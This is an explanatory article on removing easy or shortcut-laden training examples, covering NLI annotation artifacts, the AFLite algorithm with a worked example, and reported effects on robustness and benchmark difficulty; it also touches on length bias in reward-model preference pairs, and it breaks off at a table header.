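# Filtering easy examples out of training data: AFLite, data maps and preference pairs for reward models

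## Why easy training examples can mislead a model

A machine learning model learns from a training set, made up of examples that each carry a label (the recorded right answer). Filtering easy examples means deleting the ones that a model gets right most easily before training starts. The argument for this is that a model can get many of them right without learning the intended task. The practice goes against the usual instinct that more data is better and that clear cases make good teaching material.

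Photographs of cows usually contain grass, so a classifier that learns to detect grass will get most of them right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that relied on the background in this way and then failed on cows at the beach. It also describes a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that did well on scans from some hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The system had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. The grass and the metal token are shortcuts, features that predict the label in a dataset but are not what the model is meant to learn. Researchers also call a shortcut an artifact when it results from how the data was collected.

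### Telltale words in natural language inference

Much of the evidence about artifacts in text comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral to another (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It is neutral to "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true.

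These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. The resulting dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has 550,152 training pairs. Its three labels are almost equally common, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

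People who have to write that many sentences fall into routines. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) identified these routines from word counts. For an entailed hypothesis, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For a neutral one, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For a contradiction, they used "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Cats appear often in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length is also informative, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose sample answers include "animals", "outdoors" and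 a purpose clause.

A partial-input baseline measures how well such habits predict the label. It is a model given only part of the input, here the hypothesis without the premise. Because the task is to judge the relation between the two sentences, this model should do little better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues' simple classifier, which used single words and adjacent word pairs, labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports 69.0% with a neural network, which did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets tested. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports 72.0% with RoBERTa, a stronger pretrained language model.

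Replacing crowdworkers with language models makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written one. In GPT-4's training set of 133,629 pairs, the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times, and a hypothesis containing "swimming" is a contradiction 92% of the time.

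A high score for a partial-input baseline proves that the cue is in the data, but not that a model with access to both sentences relies on it. To test for that reliance, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. That gap suggests heavy reliance on artifacts, though some of the examples the classifier got wrong are presumably just harder.

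### Testing on data from elsewhere

Researchers normally test a model on examples held back at random from the same dataset. This in-distribution testing can't expose a shortcut, because the held-back examples contain the shortcut too. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons are always in the other two corners. A small network trained on this dataset does very well on new images of the same kind. On images where position no longer indicates the category, it drops to random guessing, because it learned the location and ignored the shape.

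An out-of-distribution test uses data collected independently of the training set, so shortcuts learned from the training set are less likely to work on it. Research on filtering repeatedly uses four such tests.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates to test for three related shortcuts. The broadest is to assume that a premise entails any sentence built from its own words, so that "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". The shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested four models they had trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. All four had done well on MultiNLI's own test set, but they mostly scored below 10% on the pairs where the shortcut fails, where chance is 50%. A hypothesis-only baseline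 could not have found this problem, because detecting word overlap requires both sentences.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents a benchmark collection that includes NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,100 hand-built examples tagged by the kind of reasoning they need, such as negation or world knowledge. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MultiNLI score 32.7% and 36.4% on it, close to chance. Wang and colleagues meant the set for analysing errors and comparing models, and did not expect a score on it to reflect general ability.

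In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write hypotheses that a current model would misjudge, and had other people confirm the labels. They ran three rounds, each against a stronger model.

Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension. The original SQuAD pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to each paragraph. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Filtering studies use Adversarial SQuAD to test models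 trained on QNLI, a version of SQuAD by Wang and colleagues in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

### The case for deleting easy examples, and its weak point

A model can learn a shortcut even when its training data contains examples that contradict it. In MultiNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of the contradicting examples, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could keep the shortcut and add a special rule for negation. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, and a rule that is right in about nine cases out of ten leaves little error to correct, so training does little to replace it with a better rule.

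Most training examples are also easy. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, examined four datasets with RoBERTa and found that the model predicted the vast majority of examples correctly, consistently and with high confidence. If shortcuts solve many of these, deleting those examples seems like the remedy, because the shortcuts would no longer help. To reduce its error further, the model would have to find some other feature, perhaps the one that the task is about.

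AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues studied, repeatedly deletes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably. Data maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced, sort examples by how a model's confidence in their labels changes during training. Neither method requires researchers to name the shortcuts in advance. This is an advantage over removing, say, every contradiction with "nobody" in it, because researchers can name only the shortcuts they have noticed.

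An example may be easy because it contains a shortcut or because it is a plain case of the task, and a measure of ease does not distinguish between the two. Consider two pairs that AFLite removed from SNLI. In the first, the premise is "The dog is catching a treat", the hypothesis is "The cat is not catching a treat", and the label is contradiction. A model can guess that label from the words "cat" and "not". The label is also doubtful, since the dog's treat has no bearing on the cat. In the second, the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" entails "A man smiles". This is a sound example of ordinary entailment, which a model should know. But the hypothesis is also very short and made entirely of the premise's words, so a model could get it right by understanding it or by using either of those two shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues concede that their method may remove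 "genuinely easy examples" along with the biased ones.

Gururangan and colleagues had raised this objection two years earlier. They pointed out that a dog really is an animal, and that a model may not learn this if it never sees the easy examples. They added that deletion can create new artifacts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels. In their view, the problem is the mix of examples rather than an error in any single one, and balancing the telltale words across the labels might be a better fix.

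Deleting easy examples has two further drawbacks. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training can fail altogether if none remain. They also found that the examples a model persistently gets wrong are often mislabeled, so a filter that keeps the difficult part of a dataset tends to keep its labeling errors.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The same questions arise for the data used to teach language models which answers people like. The basic example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen response is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Labelers often record how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale with as many as eight points, but developers usually reduce this to a plain choice before training.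 A pair in which one response is far better then looks the same as a pair in which the labeler barely had a preference.

A reward model learns from such pairs to give any response a score. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, originally served to match players in games. It turns the margin, meaning the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, into a probability that the chosen response wins:

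P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

If the reward model scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1, the margin is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. A margin of 0 gives 0.5, a margin of 3 gives about 0.95, and a margin of −1, where the model scores the rejected response higher, gives about 0.27.

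Training raises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising its negative logarithm. The strength with which a pair increases its own margin is proportional to one minus the probability of its recorded choice, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only about 0.05 at a margin of 3. An easy pair therefore loses most of its influence once the reward model has learned it, but by then the model may have learned it through a shortcut.

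A reward model's scores matter because developers use them to train language models. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the reward model scored the language model's responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model, called the policy, to earn higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This works because the policy contains an implied reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that one can recover a response's score from how much more probable the policy makes it than a fixed reference model does. A DPO margin is the difference between the policy's implied scores for the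 two responses in a pair.

The standard example of a shortcut in preference data is response length. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of such data, but says it is easier to detect and correct than flattery of the user. If labelers pick the longer response more often than not, a reward model can predict many of their choices by counting words and ignoring the prompt, much as a hypothesis-only classifier ignores the premise. PPO would then train the policy to write longer responses. But a longer answer is sometimes better. In one pair, the chosen response might be longer because it includes a step that the other leaves out, and in another, because it repeats itself. A reward model that counts words would get both pairs right by a large margin.

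## How AFLite finds and removes predictable examples

### Swapping wrong answers in SWAG

AFLite grew out of adversarial filtering, a method that Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced in *SWAG* (2018) to build a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, and a model has to pick the most likely ending from four. In one question, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and in the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. Most of the right endings come from the real captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, producing 1,023 candidates for each question. Machine-written text tends to differ from human writing in length and word choice, so a classifier might pick out the real ending by its style and ignore the scene.

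Adversarial filtering chooses which wrong endings to use. Each question starts with nine of the 1,023 candidates. In every round, the program randomly splits the questions into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the larger part to tell real endings from generated ones. It then searches the test questions for easy wrong endings, which are those the classifier scores below the real one, and replaces two of them with candidates from the pool that the classifier scores higher. This repeats with a new split and a newly trained classifier until the results settle.

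Zellers and colleagues deliberately gave the classifier only stylistic information, which shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. The classifier combined four small models. One used the lengths of the texts and the probabilities that a language model assigned to them. The other three used the words of the second sentence in different ways, such as an average over all of them or the order of the most common ones. Over the rounds, the combined classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Only the model based on length and probability did the filtering for the first 100 rounds, and the combined accuracy dropped substantially only after the other three were added. This kind of filter removes the cues that its own classifier can detect, but other cues can remain.

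### WinoGrande and the switch to deletion

Swapping works only where there are spare wrong answers, and an NLI pair has none. Training a new model in every round also takes a lot of compute if the model is large. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, avoids both problems. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *WINOGRANDE* to clean a new dataset of commonsense puzzles.

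WinoGrande is modeled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. The questions come in pairs, called twins. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small, so "it" means the trophy in the first question and the suitcase in the second. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions for WinoGrande. To keep them from repeating themselves, Sakaguchi and colleagues made them build each pair around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article. Three other workers then checked each question, and about 53,000 passed. A question passed if most of its checkers chose the right answer, found it clearly better than the alternative, and could not get it from the few words around the pronoun.

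A question that passes this check can still share a pattern with thousands of others. To find such patterns, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discarded those questions. They used the trained model to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stayed fixed, so they only had to train 64 logistic regressions in each round. These are linear classifiers that predict the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. AFLite deleted the questions that the classifiers predicted most reliably, up to 500 per round, without replacing them. People still answer 94% of the remaining 12,282 questions correctly.

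AFLite deleted a pair of twin sentences about a monkey who loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting or, in the other version, dull. The positive word goes with the thing he loves and the negative word with the thing he ignores, so matching the tone is enough to answer. Counting words would probably miss this pattern, since "exciting" isn't a sign of either answer by itself. Tone doesn't help with one of the pairs AFLite kept, in which the reader must decide whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time (or, in the other version, more) to get ready for school.

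Sakaguchi and colleagues tested this by comparing AFLite with a filter based on telltale words. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare the distributions of embeddings for the two answers. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random deletion, 2.42 after the word filter and 0.12 after AFLite. But they used the same RoBERTa embeddings that AFLite had used, so the drop confirms that AFLite worked in that representation but doesn't show whether a different model could still find a pattern.

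### The aim, and one score per example

Le Bras and colleagues later set out the problem that AFLite is meant to solve. It starts from a dataset D, an embedding Φ, a family of classifiers M (normally linear ones) and a minimum size n. The aim is to find the subset S that gives the classifiers the least to work with:

minimise R(Φ, S, M) over all subsets S of D with at least n examples

R, the representation bias, is the best accuracy that classifiers from M can reach on held-out examples of S when they see only the embeddings. To make R computable, Le Bras and colleagues define it as the accuracy on a held-out part T of S of a classifier trained on the rest of S, averaged over every possible T. If R is close to chance, what a linear classifier learns from one part of S does not help it classify another part.

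No computer can solve this exactly for a dataset of useful size. A set of only 100 examples has about 10³⁰ subsets. Computing R for one candidate S requires training a classifier for every possible T, and finding the best S requires repeating that for every candidate.

The average over T can be rearranged into a sum with one term per example, which is far easier to estimate. Suppose that every T has the same size. The accuracy on T is the number of correct predictions divided by |T|, the number of examples in T. Instead of adding these up one T at a time, add them up one example at a time. Each example is in T for a share |T|/|S| of the possible choices, and its contribution each time is 1/|T| if the classifier gets it right and 0 otherwise. |T| cancels, which leaves:

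R(Φ, S, M) = sum over all i in S of (1/|S|) × (how often classifiers get example i right when it is held out)

The last factor, expressed as a share between 0 and 1, is the predictability score. R is then the average predictability score in S. The examples with the highest scores contribute the most to R, so deleting them is the obvious way to lower it.

AFLite isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, because deleting examples changes the scores of those that remain. Each example's score comes from classifiers trained on the rest of S. Le Bras and colleagues note that a better procedure would retrain without each batch before removing it, to see how the removal would affect the other examples. To save computing time, they instead recalculate the scores after removing each batch.

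### The algorithm step by step

1. Train a large model on a small part of the dataset, about 10% for SNLI. This is the warm-up model. Set that part aside for good, and save the warm-up model's embedding of every other example.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training set of size t and a held-out set. Train a linear classifier on the training set and record its prediction for each held-out example. Do this m times with new random splits.
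3. For each example, divide the number of correct predictions by the number of predictions it received. This is its predictability score.
4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, but never one whose score is below a threshold τ (tau).
5. Return to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when a round finds fewer than k examples to delete, or when the dataset has shrunk to the target size n.

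A small case with made-up numbers shows why step 5 matters. There are eight hypotheses with two possible labels, and m = 8, t = 3, k = 2, τ = 0.75 and n = 4. In the first round, each classifier trains on three examples and predicts the other five, so each example gets five predictions on average. In the second round, six examples are left and the average is four. For simplicity, we treat both averages as exact counts.

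| Hypothesis | Label | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is eating | contradiction | 5/5, deleted | |
| Nobody is outside | contradiction | 5/5, deleted | |
| Nobody is smiling | contradiction | 4/5 | 2/4 |
| A person is outdoors | entailment | 4/5 | 3/4, deleted |
| A man is working | entailment | 3/5 | 2/4 |
| Two people are talking | entailment | 3/5 | 2/4 |
| The boys are playing chess | contradiction | 2/5 | 1/4 |
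| Nobody is in the street | entailment | 1/5 | 2/4 |

In round 1 the classifiers make 27 correct predictions out of 40, so R is 67.5%. Four examples reach the threshold of 0.75, but k limits the round to two deletions, so the program deletes the two with perfect scores. In round 2 the classifiers get 12 of 24 right, which is no better than guessing. Only "A person is outdoors" still reaches the threshold. The program deletes it, then stops with five examples left because it deleted fewer than k in that round.

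"Nobody is smiling" scored 0.8 in the first round, so a filter that deleted everything above the threshold at once would have removed it. AFLite keeps it because the first round deleted the two examples from which the classifiers had learned which label "nobody" predicts. "Nobody is in the street" was hard at first because its label goes against that pattern. After the first round, "nobody" occurs once with each label and no longer predicts either.

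The settings used for SNLI were m = 64, t = 50,000, k = 10,000 and τ = 0.75. After the warm-up data is removed, about 495,000 pairs remain. In the first round, each classifier predicts labels for about 445,000 of them, so a typical pair gets about 58 predictions. Guessing among three labels would give a score of about 0.33, so a score of 0.75 means that the classifiers can usually predict the label from the embedding. These settings reduced the dataset to 92,000 pairs, which works out to around 40 rounds and 2,600 classifiers. Training that many is practical only because the classifiers are linear and the embeddings never change. When 100,000 pairs are left, each classifier trains on half of them, so a pair gets only about 32 predictions and its score is less precise than at the start.

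Le Bras and colleagues wanted to keep more examples for tests on out-of-distribution data, so they stopped filtering at a fixed size of 182,000 pairs. SNLI therefore has two filtered versions, and results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

### What AFLite deletes from SNLI and what it keeps

Le Bras and colleagues show a dozen sample pairs. Most of the ones AFLite deleted contain cues that Gururangan and colleagues had already found by counting words.

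| | Label | Hypothesis | Premise, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | contradiction | A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill. | A woman is about to run on a treadmill. |
| Deleted | neutral | Three young men are watching tennis because their brother is playing. | Three young men are watching tennis on an outdoor screen. |
| Deleted | entailment | The girl is wearing a hat. | A little girl with a hat sits in the sand. |
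| Kept | contradiction | A player passing the ball in a soccer game. | A child kicks a soccer ball towards the goal. |
| Kept | neutral | A man giving a speech | An older man is speaking at a podium. |
| Kept | entailment | The people are having a food fight. | People are throwing tomatoes at each other. |

The cues in the deleted pairs above are a mention of sleeping, an added reason and word overlap. Such cues aren't enough to label the kept pairs. "Food fight" shares no telling word with its premise, so a model has to connect it with throwing tomatoes. But the podium pair might be hard because its label is wrong. Many people would say that a man speaking at a podium is giving a speech, and would label the pair as entailment.

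The filter also changes the balance of the labels, leaving many more neutral pairs than contradictions. No step of the algorithm prevents this, so if contradictions are easier to spot, the algorithm removes more of them.

### A test with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows for certain which SNLI examples contain a shortcut, so Le Bras and colleagues also built datasets where they knew. The real task was to tell which of two concentric rings a point belongs to. No straight line separates the inner ring from the outer one, so a linear classifier can't learn the task from a point's two coordinates. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (RBF SVM) can, because its boundaries can curve.

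They then gave each point extra features. For 75% of the points in each class, these features came from a distribution specific to that class and so revealed the label. For the other 25%, they were random noise. A linear classifier that used the planted features perfectly and guessed the rest would score 87.5%. They made four datasets, with the rings progressively closer together, and deliberately mislabeled some points in the one with the widest gap.

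| Separation of the rings | Logistic regression, before → after AFLite | RBF SVM, before → after AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% → 50.7% | 97.0% → 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% → 52.4% | 89.9% → 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% → 53.1% | 87.6% → 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% → 53.4% | 83.8% → 70.7% |

After filtering, logistic regression does little better than guessing, while the SVM can still solve most of the task. AFLite had removed most of the examples with planted features and kept enough of the others to learn from. The SVM loses more accuracy as the rings get closer, from 6.3 points at the widest separation to 13.1 at the narrowest. Presumably the SVM had also been relying on the planted features, and more heavily where the rings were hard to tell apart.

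The result is clean partly because the experiment was designed with a linear shortcut and a nonlinear task, so deleting whatever a linear classifier could predict was bound to target examples containing the shortcut. In real data, shortcuts and tasks may not differ in this way.

### One pass against many

AFLite trains thousands of classifiers. Le Bras and colleagues compared it with a simpler filter that trains one model and deletes the most predictable examples in a single pass. When each method cut the dataset to 92,000 pairs, RoBERTa trained and tested on the remaining pairs scored 62.6% with AFLite, 72.1% with the single-pass filter and 88.3% with random deletion. Relative to random deletion, the single-pass filter lowered the score by about two thirds as much as AFLite did.

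The comparison changes both the number of models and the number of rounds, so it can't separate their effects. There is a good argument for using multiple rounds, though. Removing some examples changes which others are predictable, as happened with the "nobody" examples in the small case above. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar loop and recalculates its scores after each batch for this reason. Using many models presumably helps too, since a prediction from one classifier is either right or wrong and depends on which examples it happened to train on. A lower score for RoBERTa means that the remaining examples are harder, which doesn't necessarily mean they contain fewer shortcuts.

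### The result depends on the embedding

AFLite treats any signal that a linear classifier can extract from the embedding as bias. This is a strong assumption, because the warm-up model has trained on tens of thousands of examples of the task, and its last layer encodes what it has learned about how to do the task properly as well as any shortcuts. The linear classifier uses both, so AFLite deletes some sound examples along with the biased ones. It also misses shortcuts that the embedding doesn't represent linearly.

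A different embedding therefore gives a different dataset. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI, 138,000 pairs remained with embeddings from ESIM, an older and weaker NLI model, 109,000 with BERT and 92,000 with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's accuracy on the three sets was 78.9%, 71.4% and 62.6%. Better embeddings make more examples count as predictable, which is a problem if the aim is to remove only the bad ones. An ideal embedding that captured only the real task would lead AFLite to delete nearly everything it could.

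Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined this dependence with 18 pretrained models. They changed AFLite so that classifiers trained on a task's training set also removed easy examples from a separate validation set, with no limit on the number removed per round. In most cases the first round removed more than half of the validation examples. Filtering with stronger models generally left harder sets, but the sets were unfair to the model used for filtering. Almost every model ranked several places lower among the 18 when the filter used its own embeddings, and none ranked higher. So part of what makes the remaining examples hard is specific to the model used for filtering.

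Embeddings can also miss shortcuts that a person could list. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ran AFLite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions in which each of 790 questions has one true and one false answer. The true answers contain more negations, among other differences in style. A classifier that used six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, could tell true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715. (The AUC is the chance that a random true answer scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) AFLite, using a general-purpose text embedding, removed 40% of the questions, leaving 476, but the AUC only fell to 0.603, so about half of the signal from these features remained. A filter aimed directly at the six features reached 0.528 with the same number of questions, though it had an unfair advantage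 because Namjoo and colleagues built it to lower this AUC.

Hiding part of the input from the classifier is one way to remove shortcuts without also removing examples that require real skill. Brown and colleagues did this for VSI-Bench, a set of questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Their classifier never saw the videos, but it could still learn, for instance, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. Any question it got right could be answered without watching the video, so deleting it couldn't remove evidence of visual skill. After they removed 54% of the questions this way, the gap between a video model's scores with and without the video was 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 after random removal. The remaining questions therefore depended somewhat more on the video. But such a classifier, like a hypothesis-only baseline in NLI, misses any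 shortcut that involves the hidden part of the input.

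## What filtering with AFLite does to accuracy and robustness

Researchers use AFLite for two purposes. Some train a model on the examples that remain, hoping that it will do better on data from elsewhere. Others filter a benchmark's test examples as well, to make the benchmark harder. Lower accuracy is a drawback for someone building a model but the intended result for someone building a benchmark, so the two kinds of experiment need to be interpreted separately.

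### Three training sets from SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues tested robustness by training RoBERTa on three versions of SNLI: the full 550,000 pairs, the 182,000 pairs that AFLite kept, and 182,000 pairs picked at random. The random subset controls for size, since filtering changes both which examples a model sees and how many. They trained on each version with five random seeds, then tested the models on HANS, NLI Diagnostics and a set of stress tests without further training.

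The HANS scores below are separate for each of its three shortcuts and cover only pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Word overlap is the broadest of the three. The subsequence shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The judge near the lawyer slept" would entail "The lawyer slept". The constituent shortcut is to assume the same of any complete clause inside the premise, so "If the judge slept, the lawyer left" would entail "The judge slept". The number after ± is the standard deviation across the five runs.

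| Test (accuracy, %) | Full, 550,000 | AFLite, 182,000 | Random, 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: word overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 94.1 ± 3.5 | 56.6 ± 14.7 |
| HANS: subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 46.3 ± 6.0 | 19.6 ± 5.6 |
| HANS: constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 38.5 ± 15.2 | 13.8 ± 2.9 |
| Diagnostics: knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 53.9 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 53.9 ± 1.5 |
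| Diagnostics: predicate-argument structure | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 69.9 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 1.1 |
| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 66.5 ± 1.7 | 65.6 ± 1.7 |
| Stress: competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 79.1 ± 1.0 | 68.4 ± 3.0 |
| Stress: distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 72.0 ± 1.8 | 73.0 ± 3.0 |
| Stress: noise (typos) | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 79.5 ± 0.4 | 78.6 ± 0.4 |

The large gains are all on HANS. Random deletion made the model worse on each of the three shortcuts, so losing two thirds of the data hurts accuracy, but AFLite's choice of examples more than made up for that loss. The 18-point gain over full data on subsequence pairs is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 17-point gain on constituent pairs is only a little over twice its standard error. The standard deviation there is 15.2 points, so two runs of the same training could easily score 25% and 50%.

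Even after filtering, the model scores below 50% on the subsequence and constituent pairs, which is worse than guessing. It still relies on those shortcuts, but less often.

The filtered model may also have gained on HANS because it answers "entailment" less often in general. AFLite could cause this, since it leaves many neutral pairs and the pairs it deletes tend to have more word overlap. Le Bras and colleagues report accuracy only on the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a model that never answered "entailment" would score 100% on those. Accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer would help to show whether this explanation is correct.

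On the other seven tests, the filtered model is within three points of the full-data model. It gained 2.1 points on world knowledge, but this can't be credited to AFLite because the model trained on the random subset did even better. It lost 2.7 points on predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom), which is at least twice the standard deviation of either set of runs. That loss is an exception to Le Bras and colleagues' claim that filtered models "consistently exceed or match" the full-data model up to the standard deviation. The 1.5-point loss on distraction, which tests the effect of added irrelevant material, is small enough to be noise.

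Le Bras and colleagues used a different procedure for Adversarial NLI. They trained each model on SNLI, then on Adversarial NLI's own training data for a given round, and tested it on that round. Starting from filtered SNLI instead of the full dataset raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in round 1, from 48.3% to 49.1% in round 2, and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round 3. The gains may be smaller in the later rounds because, as Phang and colleagues note, people wrote round 1 to fool BERT and the later rounds to fool RoBERTa, the model in this experiment. Le Bras and colleagues didn't average these results over several seeds or include a random subset of SNLI for comparison. The 0.8-point gain in round 2 is therefore little evidence that filtering helped, and any smaller SNLI training set might have produced part of the 6.6-point gain in round 1.

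### When keeping everything works better

The same comparison gave different results on images. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and ImageNet-A is a test set of photographs that image classifiers often misclassify. Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, a strong image classifier, on 20% of ImageNet to get embeddings, and used AFLite to cut the dataset to 40% of its size. They then trained EfficientNet-B7 and a smaller version, B5, on each training set.

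| Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | Full ImageNet | AFLite, 40% | Random 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

AFLite beat random deletion by one or two points, but both reduced the model's accuracy by about half or more. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference from SNLI. RoBERTa had already learned a lot about language before it was trained on NLI pairs, whereas the image models learned everything from ImageNet. ImageNet also has many classes of uneven size, which makes it harder to find a small subset that covers them all.

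*When More is Less* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in hospital data. When researchers combine X-rays from two hospitals with different rates of a disease, a model can use the hospital as a shortcut for the diagnosis. Deleting examples until both hospitals had the same rate often, but not always, improved accuracy on the patient group where the model did worst. The benefit was more consistent when the balanced and unbalanced training sets were the same size. Deletion can thus remove a harmful pattern and still do more harm than good, because the model loses data it needed.

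*Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports larger gains. The paper uses MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations in which a system helps someone find a restaurant, hotel or train. Part of the task is to choose the right entity, such as a restaurant's name, for each reply. Existing systems did this almost as well when given only frequent phrases such as "I need to". One system's entity F1 fell only from 35.8 to 34.3. The ten most common entities made up about 64% of all mentions, so a model could do fairly well by learning to guess those.

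The paper's filter closely follows AFLite. In each round, it trains 100 logistic regressions on random 30% samples and deletes every example that the regressions predict correctly at least 75% of the time. The table compares the basic model with a version that adds filtering but not the paper's other technique.

| Test (entity F1) | Basic model | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Original MultiWOZ test | 36.7 | 31.4 |
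| Words paraphrased | 11.3 | 27.2 |
| Sentences inserted | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Hotels, after training on the other domains | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| SMD, a different dialogue dataset | 13.6 | 20.4 |

Filtering lowered the score on the original test by five points and raised scores on the others by five to sixteen. Yang and colleagues used the filtered data for an additional stage of training, in which they froze the main model and trained a new final layer. The main model had already learned from the easy examples, so these results don't show what happens when a model trains only on hard ones. That earlier training may also be why the model avoided the losses seen on ImageNet. They also didn't compare against a random subset of the same size, so some of the gain might come from the extra training stage itself.

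### Making benchmarks harder

Le Bras and colleagues made harder benchmarks by filtering datasets, then training and testing models on what remained. For SNLI they used the stricter filtered version, which has 92,000 pairs. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the text datasets and EfficientNet-B7's on ImageNet. The partial-input baseline is RoBERTa given only the hypothesis or, for QNLI, only the sentence that may contain the answer.

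| Dataset | Full input, before → after | Partial input, before → after |
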